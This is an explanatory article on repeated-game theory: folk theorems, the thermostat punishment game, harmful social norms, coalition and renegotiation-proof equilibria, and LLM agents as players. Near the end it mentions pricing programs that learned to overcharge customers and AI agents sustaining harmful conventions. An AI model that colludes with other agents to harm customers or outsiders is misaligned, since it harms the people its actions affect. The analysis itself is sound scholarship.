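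| 100 for three rounds, then 99 whatever happens | 99.05 | No |
| 100 forever | 99.3 | No |
| 100 for one round, restarted after any low setting | 99.3 | Yes, from δ = 0.7 |

Punishment lasting one or two rounds without a restart doesn't deter even a perfectly patient player, who averages less than 99 degrees by ignoring the rule, but three rounds are enough. Under the limit of means, the three-round version is also subgame-perfect, because a few rounds at 100 don't change anyone's long-run average. The perfect folk theorem therefore supports this outcome with finite punishment alone.

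### How bad can it get?

Players can enforce any temperature from 30 up to just below 99.3 degrees. If they agree on a temperature T, a player who refuses to carry out the punishment gains 0.7 degrees but loses 100 − T one round later, so the discount factor δ must be at least 0.7/(100 − T). An agreement to stay at 80 degrees needs a δ of only 0.035. It is easier to deter one player from leaving a less terrible outcome, because a round at 100 degrees is then a bigger loss.

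The size of the group also matters, because each player in a larger group controls less of the average and has less to gain by acting alone. With n players, one player can always keep the average down to 100 − 70/n degrees. Ten players therefore can't hold each other above 93 degrees, and a group needs more than 70 players to enforce 99.

The thought experiment was meant as an argument against punishment. Giving players a harsher way to hurt each other lowers the minmax payoff, which allows more bad outcomes. If the players are already patient enough to cooperate, it adds no good ones. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, for example, the threat of mutual defection is enough to sustain mutual cooperation between patient players.

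This argument is right about very patient players in that game, but harsher punishment can also deter less patient players. If players in the prisoner's dilemma could credibly hold each other to −3 instead of 1, the smallest δ for cooperation would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Harsher punishment may also be the only deterrent, as in the costly-punishment game, where the column player has no mild punishment that would deter the row player. But the option that holds players to −3 also lets them enforce agreements worth −2 per round, so it can sustain worse outcomes as well as better ones.

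### Would anyone end up there?

A more practical objection is that nobody would arrive at such a rule. One commenter simulated players who chose among four strategies: always 30, always 100, a random setting, or the punishing rule. At each step, a player kept its strategy with probability 7/8 and otherwise picked one, favoring those that had earned more. In all ten runs, every player settled on 30 within 10,000 steps.

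The players started with random strategies, so at the beginning about a quarter of them always set 30. One such player is enough to make the punishment permanent. Once every round is a punishment round, the other players can't bring back 99 by complying, and each gains 0.7 degrees by setting 30 too. The simulation is good evidence that the bad outcome is hard to reach from a mixed population. It doesn't show how long players would take to leave that outcome if they all began by following the rule, a question another commenter raised.

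A group might start with such a rule because it once made sense. If the place used to be freezing, people may have agreed to keep their dials high and to punish anyone who didn't. When the climate warmed, nobody dared to be the first to turn down a dial, or even to suggest it. A ruler could also impose the rule and leave the subjects to enforce it on each other.

People sometimes enforce harmful norms. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) changed the public goods game so that each contribution made both the contributor and the group poorer. When players could punish each other, they contributed more and ended up worse off. In a second experiment, most participants thought it was socially inappropriate not to contribute, whether or not punishment was possible. They may have brought that norm from ordinary life, where contributing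 usually helps.

In this experiment, people punished those who broke a bad norm, which differs from punishing those who refuse to punish. The second kind of punishment also exists outside the laboratory. For example, families who commit honor killings may do so partly because they fear how their community will treat them if they don't.

Targeted punishments like these make a bad norm harder to break than the thermostat rule does, because that rule's only punishment falls on everyone. Suppose the prisoners could fine each other, and anyone who set 30 instead of 99 lost 2 points in the same round. If two prisoners turned their thermostats down together, each would gain 1.38 points from the cooler air but lose 0.62 overall. Someone would have to collect the fine, and a further rule would have to punish those who didn't collect it.

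### Leaving together

Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection require only that no player can gain by deviating alone. Without fines, two prisoners who permanently set 30 bring the temperature down to 98.6, even if the other 98 set 100 forever. The two are then better off than at 99, and the others can't threaten anything that would change that. The table shows how many players it takes to escape different temperatures this way.

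| Agreed temperature | Smallest δ at which the threat deters one player | Smallest group that gains by always setting 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.2 | 0.875 | 2 |
| 99 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 98 | 0.35 | 3 |
| 90 | 0.07 | 15 |
| 80 | 0.035 | 29 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 72 |

The most extreme outcome is the most fragile, because any two friends can leave at 99 degrees. Leaving at 80 degrees requires 29 players to trust each other through a period that is worse than the status quo if too few of them join, so the milder outcome is a better model of the bad conventions that last. In practice, fewer than 29 might be enough, because the remaining players would have no reason to keep setting 100 once they realized that the group wasn't coming back.

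Robert Aumann introduced a stricter test in 1959, the strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can all gain by deviating together. This test rules out every temperature above 30, since all 100 players would gain by switching to 30 together. Aumann also related the strong equilibria of a repeated game to the payoffs that groups would find acceptable in a single play, and *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960) continued this work.

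The test can also rule out every outcome. Suppose three players divide 3 points in each round by majority vote. In any division, some pair gets at most 2 points in total, and those two can vote to share all 3 instead. The third player can't stop them, so every division fails the test, including the pair's new one.

Moreno and Wooders (1996) explain that strong equilibrium is too demanding because it lets a group break an agreement in favor of a plan that the group's own members would then break. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, both players would gain by switching from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, but each would then defect. Coalition-proof equilibrium, which Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston introduced in 1987, considers only deviations that no smaller group within the coalition would want to break. It therefore accepts mutual defection in this game. It rules out the bad outcome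 in the thermostat game, because the players could all switch to 30 and nobody would then have a reason to change.

### When both sides would rather skip the punishment

Even without planning an escape from punishment in advance, the players could negotiate one after a deviation. Suppose B defects in the prisoner's dilemma, and the agreement now calls for two rounds of mutual defection. B proposes that they skip the punishment and go back to cooperating. A would get 3 in each of those rounds instead of 1, so A agrees. But if B expects A to agree, the threat of punishment doesn't deter B from defecting.

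Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, examine which threats survive renegotiation. A continuation of an equilibrium is what its strategies prescribe from some history onwards. Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is strictly better for both players than another (definition as given in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, 2025). If one were, the players would switch to it.

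In the prisoner's dilemma, this rules out grim trigger and every agreement in which the players respond to a defection with a fixed number of rounds of mutual defection before cooperating again. Cooperation is still possible if the offender is instead punished by cooperating while the other player defects, as in the earlier punishment for an identified defector. A now gets 5 in the punishment round, so A doesn't want to skip it.

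With the standard payoffs, one such round deters defection when δ is at least 2/3, because B gains 2 by defecting and loses 3 a round later. Two rounds are enough when δ is at least 0.577. At δ = 0.5, the lowest value at which grim trigger works, the players can still deter defection with a more elaborate sequence. B cooperates alone for two rounds, then defects alone for one, and then both cooperate. B's payoffs are 0, 0, 5, 3, 3, …, which average 1 per round after discounting, the same as permanent mutual defection. Farrell and Maskin credit Eric van Damme with the general result that renegotiation doesn't raise the patience needed for mutual cooperation in this game.

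In the costly-punishment game, the agreement worth (6, 6) is not renegotiation-proof at any δ below 1. Punishing the row player requires a pair of actions that pays the column player at least 6, the payoff under the agreement, or the column player would have a reason to call the punishment off. Only U and L pays that much, and the row player's best reply to L brings 7, more than the agreement pays. The one-round punishment that made the agreement subgame-perfect for δ of at least 2/7 fails because both players would rather go straight back to U and L.

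They can keep most of the gains if they change the agreement. Suppose it has the row player openly play D in a fifth of the rounds, which gives average payoffs of 6.2 and 5. After any other deviation, the row player must play U throughout the punishment, while the column player plays R with 13 percent probability. The column player averages 5.09 during the punishment, slightly more than under the agreement, and so is willing to carry it out. Even by cheating during the punishment, the row player gets at most 6.09 per round, less than the 6.2 under the agreement. By Farrell and Maskin's theorem, this works for sufficiently patient players, provided that they can check each other's randomization afterwards.

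Renegotiation benefits every player in the thermostat game. All the players have the same payoff, so whenever two continuations differ in payoff, everyone prefers the same one. Weak renegotiation-proofness therefore rules out all punishment, and the players must set 30 in every round. Farrell and Maskin analyzed only two-player games and doubted that their concepts suit larger groups, where some players might renegotiate without the rest.

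Weak renegotiation-proofness limits threats, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Two players who always defect in the prisoner's dilemma satisfy it, because their strategies have only one continuation and they have no other to switch to. Farrell and Maskin's strong version also requires that no other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is better for both players at any point. For very patient players in the prisoner's dilemma, that leaves only efficient payoffs, such as (3, 3) and (4, 1.5), where neither player can get more without the other getting less. But some games have no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium, including Farrell and Maskin's market with two price-setting firms when δ is close to 1.

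Players who can talk might not always forgive. If A lets B off today, A has some reason to expect another defection tomorrow. Farrell and Maskin assume that a new agreement replaces the old one, and they discuss colleagues who assumed otherwise. In Peter DeMarzo's model, a social norm backs the original agreement and any player can insist on returning to it at any time, so punishments that hurt both players can survive. David Pearce lets players accept a bad punishment if every other workable arrangement would involve something as bad. Under his definition, the loss from renegotiation disappears as players become very patient.

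Renegotiation is also harmless under the limit of means. Rubinstein's *Strong perfect equilibrium in supergames* (1980) studies equilibria that withstand deviations by any group, provided that groups can't coordinate their random choices. These equilibria support the same payoffs whether or not threats have to be credible after every history. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two rounds of mutual defection don't change either player's long-run average payoff, so the players have no joint reason to skip them, just as a single punisher has no reason to refuse to punish.

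Only efficient payoffs pass this test, because all the players would deviate together from an inefficient one. Finite punishment with very patient players can therefore exclude bad outcomes like the thermostat's, but only if groups can act together. Under the overtaking criterion, which counts finite losses, Rubinstein gives an example in which requiring credible threats does make a difference.

### Does the theorem predict anything?

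In *Games Economists Play*, the economist Franklin Fisher (1989) put the folk theorem bluntly: "anything that one might imagine as sensible can turn out to be the answer." He was criticizing the theory of oligopoly, which studies markets with a few large firms. The theorem shows that an economist can't predict what such firms will do from their costs and their customers' demand alone, and also has to study the setting in which they compete.

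The blog post *Economic game theory's "folk theorem" is not empirically relevant* (2015) goes further and concludes that the theorem has nothing to offer the study of human behavior, because a game theorist can reply that it allowed for whatever people do in a repeated game.

That goes too far, because an experiment can refute the claim that certain players are in equilibrium, even though it can't refute the theorem itself, which is mathematics. For example, the lone Llama agents in the diner's dilemma earned less than any equilibrium allows. Fisher's narrower point still holds, because equilibrium allows an enormous range of outcomes when players are patient.

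Replacing people with AI doesn't shrink the range of payoffs that equilibria can sustain. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) proves a "Folk Theorem for LLMs" in which the players are language models that guide large populations of randomly matched clients. If the models are patient enough, approximate equilibria can come as close as desired to any feasible and strictly individually rational payoffs.

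Something outside the theorem has to select the outcome. One candidate is a focal point, an equilibrium that stands out so much that players expect each other to choose it. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) gives each equilibrium a score for how salient it is to a player, and the focal point is the equilibrium with the highest score. In the thermostat game, 30 is the lowest setting and everyone's favorite, so newcomers would probably choose it, but players who have lived at 99 for years might find 99 more salient. Researchers can use this idea to make predictions only if they can measure salience before they see what the players choose.

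Learning may also help determine which equilibrium agents reach. According to *Whither Game Theory*, most economists have come to think equilibria arise from learning, imitation or evolution rather than from calculation. Commuters, for example, don't work out everyone else's best route before they leave home. Learning can favor some equilibria over others, as when the simulated thermostat players all settled on 30. But it needn't favor outcomes that are good for outsiders. Some pricing programs, for instance, learned to overcharge customers.

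Players can also settle the matter by talking. Farrell, in *Oligopoly Problem Trigger Strategies and Coordinated Effects*, notes that the standard theory explains how firms stick to a common understanding but assumes that they already have one. Communication can give them one, and it can also help a group abandon a bad convention. But it can also let players agree to skip a punishment that a good convention depends on.

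Finally, whoever sets the rules can prevent some of the bad outcomes. If the dials in the thermostat game went no higher than 60, no equilibrium could average more than 59.7 degrees. Telling the players which round is the last would help even more, because backward induction would lead everyone to set 30 from the start. Erasing the record of past settings would have the same effect.

An operator of AI agents can therefore break up a harmful convention by setting a known shutdown date or erasing the log, although either would also end cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Lowering the limit on the damage agents can do to each other is more selective, because it removes the worst outcomes and still lets the agents cooperate, as long as the remaining punishments are strong enough to deter cheating.
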